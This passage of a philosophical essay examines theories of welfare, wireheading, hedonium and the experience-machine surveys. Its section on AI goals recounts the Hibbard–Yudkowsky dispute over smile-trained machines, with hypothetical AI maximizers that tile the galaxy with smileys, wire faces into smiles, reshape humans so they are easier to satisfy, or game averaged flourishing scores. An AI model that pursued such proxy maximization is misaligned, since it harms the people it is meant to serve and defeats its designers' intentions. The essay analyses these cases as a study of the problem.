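A cap is cruder, because someone who has reached it gains nothing from even the happiest week of her life. Pain also causes problems. If the cap of 30 applies to the balance of pleasure over pain, a person with a balance of 50 could suffer 15 units of toothache and be no worse off, since her balance would still be above the cap at 35. If the cap applies only to pleasure, someone with 100 units of pleasure and 40 of pain gets 30 − 40 = −10 from the two together, although she has far more pleasure than pain.

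A proposal by Jennifer Hawkins, which Woodard describes in *Hybrid Theories*, suggests a better reason for something like a cap. Hawkins draws a line at the point where a person's mood is so low that it distorts her judgment and makes everything in her life seem worthless. Improving her mood takes priority below that line, while her informed preferences take priority above it. Hawkins doesn't use a list, but a list theorist could borrow this structure to say that pleasure matters most for people who have too little of it to live well.

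The last two rules make the value of pleasure depend on the other goods. If we multiply, adding a single shallow friendship to a wired life with no other goods raises its value from 0 to 20,480. A maximizer would supply the friendship and change nothing else. The rule in the bottom row is safer, because the maximizer gains nothing from extra bliss unless it provides friendship and knowledge to match. But that rule gives a wired life of pure bliss no more value than a dreamless sleep.

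The other goods need limits too. If important knowledge adds value without limit, a maximizer could sacrifice everyone's pleasures and friendships to create a joyless mind that does nothing but learn.

### Many small lives

A cap inside each life keeps a maximizer from wiring existing people, but it can still replace them with new blissful minds, or hedonium. With the cap, a wired life is worth 30, so three of them are worth more than one ordinary life. If a wired mind needs only a thousandth of the resources that a person needs, the maximizer can replace one person with a thousand wired minds, worth 30,000 in total. More generally, suppose a life of pure bliss is worth *w*, an ordinary life is worth *W*, and both are positive. Replacing people with blissful minds raises the total whenever the maximizer can run more than *W*/*w* of these minds on one person's resources.

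A utilitarian can rule out hedonium, however few resources it takes to make, by giving a life of pure bliss no value. Or she can hold that enough flourishing lives are better than any number of merely blissful ones, but then she faces the gradual chains of lives that were a problem for Mill. Even under the rule in the bottom row, the wired life with one shallow friendship is worth 2 units, so thirty-one such lives are worth more than an ordinary one. A maximizer would look for the least resource-intensive mind that can have a friend or know something important. Such minds might already exist, since Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that leading theories of welfare, together with many theories of the mind, imply that some existing software has welfare.

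### Enjoying what is worthwhile

Philosophers have reasons for the rules that combine pleasure with other goods, apart from wanting to get the right answer. Some hedonists claim that knowledge would not be good for someone who got no enjoyment from it, and infer that only the enjoyment is good. In a passage that Woodard quotes, Parfit replies that this inference assumes that the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts. Knowledge alone and enjoyment alone might each be worth little, while the enjoyment of knowledge is worth a great deal.

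Woodard calls a theory of welfare "hybrid" if how much one factor contributes to welfare depends on another. Shelly Kagan proposes that a person is well off when there are objective goods in her life and she enjoys having them. Robert Adams says welfare is the enjoyment of the excellent, and Joseph Raz says it consists mainly of success in pursuing worthwhile goals. The enjoyment need not come at the same time as the good. In Adams's example, a woman who swims the English Channel is cold, tired and anxious for most of the swim, but savours the achievement afterwards.

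Kagan's and Adams's theories require both enjoyment and something worth enjoying, so they imply that pleasure from the electrode adds nothing to welfare. Hooker thinks this requirement is too strict. In an example that Woodard reports, Ajay has some success in worthwhile pursuits, then discovers a drink that he savours every night before bed. The drink has nothing to do with his pursuits, yet he seems slightly better off for it. Sarch (2009), in *On the Objectivity of Welfare*, likewise holds that a life without success in any worthwhile project can contain some welfare if it is pleasant enough, and that a successful life can contain some welfare without any pleasure.

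In reply, Adams suggests that enjoying a physical pleasure is normally a way of enjoying healthy life, which he counts as an excellence. Kagan suggests that in every sensory pleasure we may be enjoying the goodness of our own bodies. Ajay's drink then counts. But if Kagan is right about every sensory pleasure, the sensations that an electrode produces in a living person may count too, and the theory would no longer rule out wiring people. Adams can respond that a wired life isn't healthy.

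Woodard points out that a hybrid theorist can relax the requirement by letting enjoyment and objective value each count for something alone and for more in combination. Ajay's drink can then count as good for him, but the problem with addition returns. Suppose pleasure in something worthless counts for a tenth of its amount. The wired life is then worth 2,048, still more than 60. If the theorist also limits such pleasures to 5 units per life, she protects existing people, but thirteen wired minds are together worth 65. She can't give pleasure in worthless things a positive value in every life, add up welfare across lives, and also rule out hedonium regardless of the resources needed to make it.

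Sarch, in *Multi‐Component Theories of Well‐being and Their Structure*, agrees that the simplest way of combining the components of well-being is inadequate. He favours the Discount/Inflation Theory, whose components are happiness and success. A more sophisticated formula may well give better results for single lives, but it can't remove the difficulty about hedonium if, as Sarch believes, a life whose only good is pleasure still has positive welfare.

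### Why these goods and not others

Critics complain that a list is arbitrary, whereas hedonism and the preference theory each explain welfare with one idea. Rice (2013), in *Defending the Objective List Theory of Well-Being*, replies that there is no conceptual reason to favour a theory with a single good. Fletcher regards hedonism itself as a list with one item. Hedonists have no deeper explanation of why pleasure and nothing else is good for people, and preference theorists have none of why satisfied desires are good. Hurka's version of perfectionism does offer a common explanation, that these goods develop what is essential to human beings, but it has difficulty explaining why Ajay's drink is good for him.

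A list theorist can still test whether a good belongs on her list. Hooker imagines two lives for the same person that are as alike as possible, except that one contains more of a candidate good. If that life is no better for the person, the candidate doesn't belong on the list. If it is better, he checks whether something else explains the difference. For example, achievement might seem good only because it brings pleasure. Hooker grants that the two often go together, but answers that people sometimes sacrifice pleasure and friendship for an achievement, and that some never find out they succeeded.

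Fletcher recommends similar comparisons, but his list is different. He leaves out knowledge because he suspects it benefits people only as a success in their inquiries or an exercise of intellectual virtue, so listing it would count the same benefit twice. Hooker can reply that people gain some important knowledge without seeking it, and that gaining it this way is not an achievement. The dispute doesn't affect whether one should enter the machine, but it might matter a great deal to an agent that needs an exact list.

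The rule for combining the goods is harder to defend than the goods themselves. Comparing pairs of lives gives some support for including friendship on the list. Nobody has a similar argument for capping pleasure at 30 units rather than 300, and a list theorist may want a cap only because without one her theory would favor the machine. She can reasonably reply that our judgments about trade-offs are vague and that her theory should be too. But a maximizer needs a specific number, and a small difference in that number could determine whether it builds hedonium.

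### Goods that leave a person cold

Peter Railton rejected any "intolerably alienated conception of someone's good", on which something could benefit a person without appealing to him at all. A committed hermit may deny that friends who interrupt his solitude do him any good, and it is hard to show that he is wrong.

Fletcher replies that every good on his list includes a positive attitude. Friendship requires affection and achievement requires an aim, so nobody who is indifferent to everything can have these goods. He adds that hedonists have no advantage here, since hedonism implies that any pleasure an ascetic feels is good for him, even if he fears it will corrupt his soul. Woodard objects that a person can be happy without valuing happiness, and that Fletcher's reply doesn't work for lists that include knowledge, which requires no positive attitude. Hooker instead accepts that an achievement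 can benefit someone who rejects it.

Hybrid theories seem to do better because they require the person to enjoy the good. But Chris Heathwood imagines choosing a concert as a reward for a friend who would be ecstatic at Madonna's and only mildly enjoy Miles Davis's. If a hybrid theory ranks Davis's music far enough above Madonna's, it implies that the Davis concert would be better for her. Woodard answers that other hybrid theories give priority to how much she enjoys the music. That seems right about the concert, but the more priority a theory gives to the degree of enjoyment, the closer it comes to implying that people should enter the machine, where they would enjoy everything as much as possible.

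The wired person is herself a case of alienation. She is ecstatic, and friendship does not appeal to her. If something is good for her only when it engages her, lacking friends is no loss to her in her present state. A list theorist can answer that friendship would have engaged her before she was wired, or would engage her if she knew more, but this answer relies on idealized preferences and shares their problems.

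Some people object instead that lists are elitist or invite coercion. Fletcher answers that what is good for people is a separate question from what we may do to those who don't care about the items on the list. A utilitarian can't separate these questions so easily, as the case of forced pleasure showed. If autonomy is on the list, she has a reason not to force the hermit to make friends, in addition to the misery it would cause him. But she must then weigh autonomy against the other goods, and enough friendship and achievement could outweigh it.

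### Goods as means to happiness

A hedonist can also apply her debunking explanations to the list, arguing that we would think friendship, knowledge and achievement good in themselves even if they were only means to happiness. Hooker's comparisons don't answer this argument. He stipulates that the two lives contain the same pleasure, but people's habit of valuing friendship may still affect their judgment when friendship brings no extra pleasure.

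The list theorist can reverse this argument. Pleasure gets animals to eat, cooperate and learn, so perhaps we value it so highly only because it usually accompanies things that are good for us. The hedonist will again appeal to introspection, but failing to detect friendship's value by introspection isn't evidence against that value. Neither account of why we value these things shows which view is right, but the debunking does lower the confidence anyone should have in a particular list, and especially in precise weights.

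### Flourishing as a goal for AI systems

Some AI researchers now propose lists of this kind as goals for their systems. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue that AI systems should actively support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. The group includes researchers at Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They cite Tyler VanderWeele's work, which divides flourishing into physical and mental health, life satisfaction, meaning and purpose, character and virtue, and close relationships. They worry that a system which only satisfies preferences may flatter people when they need the truth.

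Laukkonen and colleagues describe hedonism, desire theories, objective lists and perfectionism, and decline to choose among them. They expect the goods to support one another, since virtue helps people reach meaningful goals, and reaching them brings satisfaction and happiness. That is probably true of most lives today. But wireheading separates pleasure from the other goods, so judging it requires a rule for weighing them, which their synthesis of the four theories doesn't supply. They want models that can reason about trade-offs between goods, but they leave it to users and communities to decide what a system should pursue, and warn against treating well-being as a single objective to maximize.

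This is a sensible policy for an assistant with many users, who may want different balances of study, work and friendship. In practice, it also lets users' preferences determine how much each good counts. A user who knowingly asks for help to live on pleasure alone would seem entitled to it, whatever an objective list implies about her welfare.

Developers who want to measure progress can't leave the weights open. Laukkonen and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark by Hilliard and colleagues on the dimensions of human flourishing as an early attempt at measurement. Combining several such dimensions into one score requires a rule. Suppose a system scores 100 on four dimensions and 0 on relationships. The ordinary average is 80, while the geometric mean, which multiplies the five scores and takes the fifth root, is 0. If developers train a system to raise the ordinary average, the system can make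 up for neglecting relationships by doing better on whatever is easiest to improve.

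## The reply that the counterexamples maximize a faulty measure

A utilitarian can reply that the worlds critics use against her maximize a bad measure of welfare, like a score for how well people live that rises while they lose their friends. Yampolskiy (2014) counts counterfeiting as wireheading in a loose sense. Money is meant to measure the value of goods and services, and a counterfeiter makes the money without making any goods. Forgery doesn't show that goods are not worth having. Likewise, a galaxy full of smiling faces, dopamine or huge numbers in reward circuits may contain no welfare at all. If such a galaxy is dreadful, a utilitarian should agree that it is, because it is also bad by her theory. But this reply works only where the machine's measure has diverged from pleasure.

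### From a theory to a signal

A hedonist who wants a machine to maximize pleasure starts from her theory of welfare. She then needs a specification, a definition of pleasure exact enough for a program to use. She also needs a signal the program can detect, because it cannot detect pleasure directly.

Suppose the machine's designer specifies pleasure as smiling, and her signal is the number of smiles a camera program counts. If the machine puts up posters of smiling faces, the count rises although nobody is smiling, and the signal is at fault. If it operates on people so that they can't stop smiling, the count is accurate, but the specification is at fault because a smile no longer indicates pleasure. Now suppose the specification and the signal are perfect, and the machine gives everyone the greatest possible pleasure and nothing else. If that outcome is bad, the fault must lie in hedonism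 or in the duty to maximize.

*Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* quotes a definition of technical failure by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, that covers both the posters and the surgery. In a technical failure, the code runs as written but does not do what the programmers thought it would. Yudkowsky contrasted this with philosophical failure, in which the programmers succeed in building the wrong thing. Only a philosophical failure can count against a theory of welfare.

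### The machine trained on smiles

The best-known dispute about such failures began with a proposal by Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) wanted to give powerful machines an unconditional love for all humans, because he thought laws such as Isaac Asimov's would always be ambiguous. Designers would first train simple machines to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the result into more complex machines, which would get positive reinforcement when people were happy and negative reinforcement when they were not.

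Hibbard warned that a machine whose only goal was to maximize average happiness might cause the deaths of unhappy people. In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (2005), he suggested that the machine keep counting people after they die, at the lowest possible level of happiness. Hedonists don't believe that the dead are in agony, so this specification deliberately departs from their theory to stop the machine from gaining by killing anyone.

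Yudkowsky thought the whole approach was fatal. Hibbard (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, quotes his objection that vast numbers of tiny mannequins would satisfy such a machine, which would seem to work well until it was powerful enough to replace people with them. Hibbard answered that an intelligent mind would build a model of the world in which happiness goes with family life, freedom, friends and meaningful work. He wrote that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice was one of his own basic values, and that it had never tempted him to replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

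In a book chapter he circulated in 2006, Yudkowsky replaced the mannequins with tiny molecular smiley faces covering the galaxy. In *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) protested that a superintelligence would recognize human expressions better than any human does. He asked Yudkowsky not to assume a system so poorly implemented that it failed at distinctions people find trivial.

Yudkowsky (2006) replied that such a mistake looks foolish only when compared with what the programmers intended. The machine does not review its code and reject it when the result is wrong, because the machine *is* the code. While it is weak, it can't make molecular smiley faces, so nobody teaches it that they don't count. Once it can make them, a vast number of them outweighs the programmers' frowns.

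In *Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky added that telling two things apart is different from classifying them. A superintelligence could easily tell a molecular smiley from a human face and still put both in the category that its reward depends on. He illustrated the problem with a story that he had never been able to trace and that may not be true. In the story, researchers working for the US Army had 100 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained a neural network on half of each set, and it classified the other 100 photographs perfectly. It did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests, because it had learned to recognize the weather in the researchers' photographs, which showed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones.

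The photographs fitted both "tank" and "cloudy day", and a set of examples always fits many concepts. A black-and-white image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible images and 2^(2⁶⁵⁵³⁶) ways to sort them into smiles and everything else. If the training set has human smiles as positive examples and frowns, cats and boats as negative ones, both "human smile" and "anything shaped like a smile" fit it. Which concept the machine learns depends on how it generalizes. More computing power doesn't settle the matter, since a much larger network could also have learned "cloudy day" instead of "tank".

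Hibbard made a better case in a message of 15 June 2006. He argued that people constantly rely on one another to classify things alike, and that they agree almost unanimously that a smiley face is not a human. A machine rewarded for agreeing with people as it learned a category would therefore learn the human category. He had already replaced the hard-wired recognition in a 2004 paper with recognition that the machine keeps relearning in this way. Yudkowsky answered in *Magical Categories* that the machine could then mass-produce things that resemble, by its own concepts, programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!"

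Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, agrees with Hibbard that reducing happiness to a number of smileys is hardly a sign of intelligence, though he grants that badly specified goals are a real problem. In his retelling, the machine itself notices that happy people smile and adopts smiles as its measure, which would be stupid. In the original dispute, though, the designers choose the measure, and a machine that fully understands what they meant may still have smiles as its goal. Yudkowsky is right about this, even if his example makes the machine look sillier than necessary.

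*Magical Categories* also considers what would happen if Hibbard gave a machine exactly his own concept of a human smile. Once it was powerful enough, the machine would wire people's faces into permanent smiles and start making copies. In terms of the three layers, the molecular smileys result from a faulty signal and the wired faces from a faulty specification. A hedonist can consistently condemn both, so the dispute up to this point is no evidence against hedonism.

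Hibbard later came to want machines to promote long-term life satisfaction and not just visible happiness, but he admitted that this goal had a different flaw. Hibbard (2012), in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, acknowledged that a machine with this goal would modify humans to make them easier to satisfy, and said that this admission made the argument about smiley faces moot. The modified humans really would be satisfied with their lives, so someone who thinks that welfare is just life satisfaction can't call this result an error. Hibbard did call it one, so he must have cared about something more, perhaps satisfaction by the standards people have now. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, accordingly proposed that a machine should judge outcomes at one time from the perspective of humans at a different time.

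### What the electrode produces

Brain research also gives the reply some support by casting doubt on whether the original wireheads enjoyed the stimulation. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would press a lever to send a brief current through electrodes in their brains. One rat averaged more than 700 presses an hour. Olds took the pressing as a sign that the stimulation was pleasurable, according to *Endogenous opioids in the olfactory tubercle and their roles in olfaction* (2024).

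Early evidence suggested that electrical brain stimulation did not work like an ordinary satisfaction. A leading theory of the time held that rewards work by reducing a drive, as food reduces hunger. But Shizgal notes in *Brain Stimulation Reward* that stimulation at many sites arouses an animal instead of calming it, and at some sites makes sated animals start eating and drinking again.

The psychiatrist Robert Heath implanted electrodes in the brains of human patients in New Orleans. One patient, whom he called B-19, pressed a button to stimulate himself as many as 1,500 times in a three-hour session and protested when the staff disconnected him. Heath described him as almost overwhelmed by euphoria, but Heath was hardly a neutral observer, because he was trying to turn B-19, who was gay, heterosexual. In 1986 the neurologist Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman who had an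 electrode implanted for chronic pain. She stimulated herself all day, neglected her hygiene and her family, and developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. She reported erotic sensations, but also anxiety and extreme thirst.

People who behave like this evidently want the current. Whether they also like it is a separate question, which the neuroscientist Kent Berridge and others have found ways to study. Rats, monkeys and human babies make similar faces, such as rhythmically sticking out the tongue, when they taste something sweet, and different faces when they taste something bitter. Researchers use these expressions to measure "liking", the pleasure of a reward when it arrives. They measure "wanting", the pull towards the reward, by how much an animal seeks or consumes. *Liking, Wanting and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction* (Berridge and Robinson, 2016) explains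 that different brain circuits mediate the two.

Dopamine is mainly involved in wanting. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) summarizes human evidence that drugs that block dopamine receptors reduced people's desire for more food, cocaine or heroin, but not their ratings of how much they liked them. Stimulating the dopamine system can also increase wanting without increasing liking. Berridge and Kringelbach (2015), in *Pleasure systems in the brain*, conclude that the classic pleasure electrodes may not generate pleasure. *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain*, an article in Scientific American, suggests that they may only trigger a craving, which would explain the frantic pressing.

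Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, apply the distinction to drugs. Their theory, first published in 1993, holds that repeated use can make some people's dopamine systems lastingly over-reactive, so that they want a drug more and more without liking it any better. The review covers thirty years of work, but Robinson and Berridge are assessing their own theory.

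If they are right, a machine that maximized dopamine would fill the world with desperate people who enjoyed very little, and a hedonist would be as horrified as anyone. Muehlhauser and Helm identify the human reward system with dopamine, so their machine that maximizes reward signals would produce the same result when it worked on human brains.

The evidence is limited because a rat's face is only an indirect sign of what the rat feels, and Heath's report of euphoria, though partial, is still some evidence of pleasure. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning* also treats the separation of wanting from liking as an exception that often involves artificial interference with dopamine. This caveat doesn't exclude the classic wirehead, because an electrode in the brain is artificial interference.

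A more serious limit of this reply is that liking also has brain circuits, which a better-informed machine would use. According to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018), the circuits for liking are small and fragile, while those for wanting are large and robust, which may be why intense pleasures are rarer in life than intense desires. Researchers have found small regions that can amplify liking, called "hedonic hotspots", in the nucleus accumbens, the ventral pallidum and parts of the cortex. *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle* (2026) reports another, where several drugs increased rats' liking for sugar.

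These experiments strengthen the response to a taste already in the animal's mouth, which is far less than permanent bliss. But Muehlhauser and Helm used the same line of research as the basis for their example of people who lie motionless in bliss. The research therefore gives a hedonist good reason to dismiss the wirehead of the 1950s, but not one designed using the later findings.

### Would she regret it?

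One test can separate measurement errors from consequences of a theory. It asks whether someone who holds the theory, and knows everything about the outcome, including what it is like to be each mind in it, would regret that the machine did this rather than something else in its power. If she would, the specification or the signal was at fault. Otherwise, the machine has done what her theory recommends, and anyone who finds the outcome bad has an objection to the theory.

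"Regret" here means judging by the theory's standards that the machine should have acted differently. A shudder alone doesn't count, since a hedonist might shudder at a world she considers best, as a person may shudder at necessary surgery. The judgment must also be the one she would have made before the machine acted on her, because otherwise the machine could pass the test by altering her. The table applies the test to a simple hedonist, who counts only the amount of pleasure and takes pleasure to be something like what neuroscientists call "liking."

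| Outcome | What the machine has produced | Would she regret it? | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular smiley faces | Shapes, with nobody smiling | Yes | Signal |
| People with faces wired into a smile | Real smiles, perhaps with no pleasure | Yes | Specification |
| Brains flooded with dopamine | Craving, with little enjoyment | Yes | Specification |
| Reward counters at their maximum | Large numbers | Yes, if the circuits feel nothing | Specification |
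| People in bliss, lying motionless | Intense pleasure | Not for the sake of ordinary life | In the theory, if anywhere |
| Hedonium | The greatest possible pleasure | No | In the theory, if anywhere |

A hedonistic utilitarian might think the designers were wrong to specify *human* pleasure, because the motionless people's bodies take up resources that could support more pleasure in simpler minds. But correcting that mistake would replace the people with hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, and would not bring back their friendships or their work.

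A hedonist may fairly doubt that the smallest possible minds in Muehlhauser and Helm's example can feel anything, or that their pleasure can match ours. But if such minds feel nothing, they are not hedonium, and a pleasure-maximizing machine with this information would build minds just large enough to feel the pleasure. The universe would then contain fewer, larger minds, and the hedonist would still have no reason to regret this.

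The hedonist also can't treat the monotony of the result as a sign that something went wrong. *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* argues that even an agent with the full complexity of human values might create a simple future. Monotony is even weaker evidence of a mistake for a hedonist, whose theory contains only one value. Variety matters to her only as far as it increases pleasure, so it is unnecessary if a machine can keep a pleasure permanently fresh.

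Followers of other theories would regret different worlds. A follower of Mill who ranks higher pleasures above any amount of lower ones would regret hedonium, but not a world of Nozick's machines. A preference theorist who counts each newly satisfied preference as a gain would not regret the lamp minds. Either of them can blame a faulty measure for some of these worlds, but not for the ones that her own theory ranks highest.

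### Whether the reply can ever lose

Critics may suspect the reply is too convenient. Whenever a machine produces something horrible, the utilitarian can say that its designers specified welfare badly, so no outcome could ever count against utilitarianism. Yudkowsky made a similar complaint to Hibbard about algorithms, which was that one can always appeal to a different implementation that, in some unspecified way, doesn't have the problem.

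Hibbard had already replied in 2003 that Yudkowsky's argument would work against *any* definition of value grounded in something observable. He added that Yudkowsky's institute avoided the problem only by recommending a goal that it had not grounded in anything, so a designer could interpret it as he liked. Both complaints have some merit, because a definition too vague to attack can't guide a machine, but making it exact enough to test gives critics something to attack.

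The utilitarian's best answer is to state, before she hears about a particular outcome, what pleasure is, how pleasures in different minds add up, and whether repetition makes a pleasure worth less. We can then apply the regret test to what she said. If she never mentioned repetition but later condemns hedonium for being repetitive, she has changed her theory. The new theory may be better, but the critic was still right about the old one.

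Committing to a definition of pleasure can also weaken the utilitarian's reply to some of the easy cases. If she defines a pleasure as an experience that the subject wants to continue, B-19's sessions may have been extremely pleasant whether or not he liked them, because he wanted them to go on. She then can't use the research on wanting and liking to argue that the electrode gave him little pleasure. If she defines pleasure as a felt quality instead, she can use the research, but she has to say what feeling the hamburger and the game of water polo have in common.

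Heylighen argues that no physically possible computer could work out a complete measure of value, because too many variables interact in any realistic decision. If he is right, a utilitarian can truthfully say of any machine anyone builds that it maximizes a faulty measure. That should worry engineers, but it doesn't protect the theory, because a thought experiment needs no specification. The critic can leave out the machine and ask the hedonist whether the world with the most pleasure, on whatever account of pleasure she thinks correct, would be best. She has to answer from her theory, and if she says yes, she must again explain why the common reaction to that world is a bias.

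Objective-list theories are harder to test by counterexample when their proponents decline to weigh the goods exactly. The proponents can attribute any bad outcome to wrong weights, because they have not said which weights are right. Until they give at least a range, nobody can tell whether a world that horrifies them follows from their theory or from a misreading of it.

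## Are the intuitions reliable? What the surveys found

Critics who test a theory of welfare against a horrifying world rely on people's judgments about that world. Nozick expected most readers to refuse his experience machine because they care about more than how life feels. Since 2010, philosophers have asked students, online workers and one another about versions of the machine. The share who choose it has ranged from 10 to 87 percent, depending on the story. Much of this variation arises because people value several things and the stories offer them in different amounts. This explanation is simpler than the one hedonists often infer, that bias produces the refusals.

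### Waking up inside the machine

De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, questioned the assumption that people refuse the machine because they value reality. He asked students to imagine learning that they had been living in a machine and could now unplug. One version didn't describe their real life. In another they were prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and in a third they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco. About 24 students read each version.

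Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, notes that only 3 of 24 students chose reality in De Brigard's prison version. The other 87 percent stayed in the machine. When the alternative was Monaco, 50 percent stayed. Reality without a description was about as attractive as Monaco, according to Weijers's (2019) conference slides, *There's No Place Like Home*. De Brigard also tried a version in which life outside was "not at all like the life you have experienced so far", and 59 percent stayed.

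The often-quoted figure that 13 percent of people would leave the machine comes from the prison version. The Internet Encyclopedia entry gives this figure as the result of reversing Nozick's case and doesn't mention the prison. But someone can choose the machine over a prison cell without being biased towards the status quo. De Brigard also never gave his students Nozick's original story, so any comparison with it has to use a different group of people.

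The Monaco result is better evidence of bias. A hedonist should leave the machine for a more pleasant life, and so should someone who values reality, yet half the students stayed. De Brigard concluded that people want pleasure but also want things to stay as they are. But with only 24 students, the true share could easily be anywhere from about 30 to 70 percent.

De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still defends this interpretation and adds risk aversion as another possible cause. He also points out that users find meaning and fulfilment in Second Life, an online virtual world. But other users control most of the characters they befriend there, so people can enjoy Second Life and still care whether their friends are real.

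### A choice on behalf of Boris

Weijers ran larger surveys. In August 2012 he handed out questionnaires in four first-year university classes, two in philosophy and two in marketing. Each student read one of seven stories. Of the 79 who read Nozick's 1974 version, 66 (84 percent) refused the machine.

Weijers then sorted the reasons they gave. About 34 percent of those who refused had rejected something the story stipulated, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down. He judged that another 10 percent had added something that wasn't in the story. If we discard all of these refusals but keep every acceptance, about 37 refusals and 13 acceptances remain, so 74 percent of the remaining answers are still refusals. People's stated reasons may not be their real ones, but misreadings of the kind he found can't explain the majority on their own.

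Weijers designed his other stories to remove distractions and reduce status quo bias. The last is about a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine, and nearly all his least enjoyable ones in reality. He must now spend the rest of his life in one or the other, and will forget having chosen. Weijers asked which option was best for Boris himself, ignoring the effects on anyone else.

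This time 54.5 percent chose the machine. Rowland's *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (2017) reports a sample of 82 students, but Weijers's own notes give 77. The smaller number fits better, since 42 out of 77 is 54.5 percent and no whole number out of 82 gives that figure.

Acceptance was about 40 percentage points higher for this story than for Nozick's, and Weijers's slides break the increase into three steps. Removing factors he considered irrelevant added 16 points, choosing for a stranger added 12, and having the stranger already spend half his life in the machine added another 12. In an earlier survey in 2011, the last change also raised acceptance by 12 points, from 45 of 93 students to 75 of 124.

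Only the last step deals directly with the status quo, though choosing for a stranger may also weaken people's attachment to their own lives. On these figures, status quo bias accounts for between 12 and 24 of the 40 points. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, suggests about 25, with a question mark on each side of the number. The effect is considerable, but it leaves much of the resistance to the machine unexplained.

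The Internet Encyclopedia entry says that the Boris result contradicts the large majorities who choose reality in Nozick's case. The result does weaken the claim that almost everyone puts reality first. But the machine gives Boris a much more enjoyable life, so anyone who judged only by pleasure would choose it for him, and 45 percent didn't. Weijers concluded only that the story provides no strong evidence for or against theories on which nothing but experience affects welfare.

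Rowland adds that even people who chose the machine for Boris need not be hedonists. They may think contact with reality is good for him, but he would gain more from the extra pleasure. Rowland calls this view "Pleasure-Weighted Non-Hedonism" and gives the example of someone whose real life is lonely, painful and without achievement. Someone with this view could recommend the machine to her and still think she loses something by going in.

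### Losing the people one knows

In 2011 the philosopher Basil Smith proposed a different explanation of De Brigard's results. A student who unplugs loses everyone she knows, whether she wakes up in prison or in Monaco. She may reasonably want to keep her friends, and Smith argued that this preference is not a bias. In one version of his survey, he stressed that people who unplugged would have to begin a new life in reality, and 71 percent chose to stay in the machine. His respondents came from two countries and many walks of life, which partly answers the worry that De Brigard's students were unusual.

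Smith also tried a version in which the people and places from the machine are recreated in reality, so that nothing seems to change. Weijers accepts that losing one's relationships makes status quo bias look stronger than it is, but he thinks some bias remains. In his slides, he concedes that Smith's explanation fits both De Brigard's results and his own.

However, Smith's explanation is awkward for critics of hedonism. In the story, a person has just learned that her friends in the machine are simulations. If she stays to be with them, she keeps the experience of friendship but no real friends. Weijers suggests that whether her preference is a bias may depend on whether relationships must be real to be worth keeping.

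To test the effect of relationships, he surveyed American online workers with at least a high-school education. They read that it was 2062 and that they could have a permanent place in a machine they had already tried. Life in it would be vastly more enjoyable, with no illness or disability. Each machine served one person, so nobody else in it was real, but the user would meet enhanced versions of her favourite people. Of 140 respondents, 42 percent thought accepting would be best for them.

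Another 101 respondents read the same story with the added detail that their family, friends and dependants had all accepted places in machines of their own and would have no further contact with them, whatever the respondents chose. Acceptance rose to 68 percent. Weijers concludes that reality is about half as valuable to people when they lose their existing relationships, and that they care more about other people than about reality.

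That conclusion goes too far, because the addition changes several things at once. Staying out now means a lonelier and less pleasant life, which a hedonist would also count against it. Everyone the respondent trusts has also chosen the machine, which amounts to a recommendation. And a person who cares about having real friends can no longer keep hers by staying out. The second story does show that 32 percent of respondents would stay in reality without their family and friends, even though the machine is far more enjoyable.

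Weijers calls the first story a clean version of Nozick's original and finds it impressive that 42 percent accepted. That figure is hard to compare directly with the 16 percent of students who accepted Nozick's own version, because the respondents were different and the first story adds the attraction of freedom from illness. Nozick also did not say that readers had already tried the machine and knew what it was like.

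Weijers also found that people who were interested in virtual reality, or who had felt depressed during the past week, were more likely to say they would plug in. He tested many traits without correcting for the number of tests, which he calls "fishing", so some of the associations may be due to chance. The link with depression would make sense, since someone whose real life feels bad has less to lose by leaving it.

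### Separating pleasure from reality

In most of these stories the machine offers more pleasure and less reality, so a respondent's choice reflects her opinions of both. Researchers tried to separate these opinions in two surveys.

Rowland rewrote the story so that Boris's two possible lives are equally happy and equally long. In the new version, the machine is safe, half of Boris's best experiences so far happened in reality, and he will remember nothing about the choice. Of 81 online workers, 73 said the real life was best for Boris. Seven of the other eight gave explanations showing that they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

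The Internet Encyclopedia entry calls the study severely flawed because respondents had no option to say that the lives were equally good. Rowland had anticipated this objection. Only one of the 73 explained that it made no difference which life Boris chose, and most wrote that reality matters in itself. People who thought the lives were equally good should also have split roughly evenly between the two boxes, so the missing option probably did not create the majority.

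The freebie problem does limit what the majority shows, because Boris loses nothing by living in reality. Rowland's survey shows which life people favor when both are equally happy, but not how much pleasure they would give up for reality. Respondents may also have reacted to the labels, since "the real life" sounds better than "the Experience Machine life".

In 2018 Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven took the opposite approach and changed the machine into a pill. The pill has similar effects on mood, making a person feel much better, but it doesn't change her perception of the world. Among respondents, 53 percent accepted the pill, compared with 29 percent for the machine. As the Internet Encyclopedia entry points out, the pill changes the question from whether she would give up reality for pleasure to whether she wants feelings that may not suit her situation.

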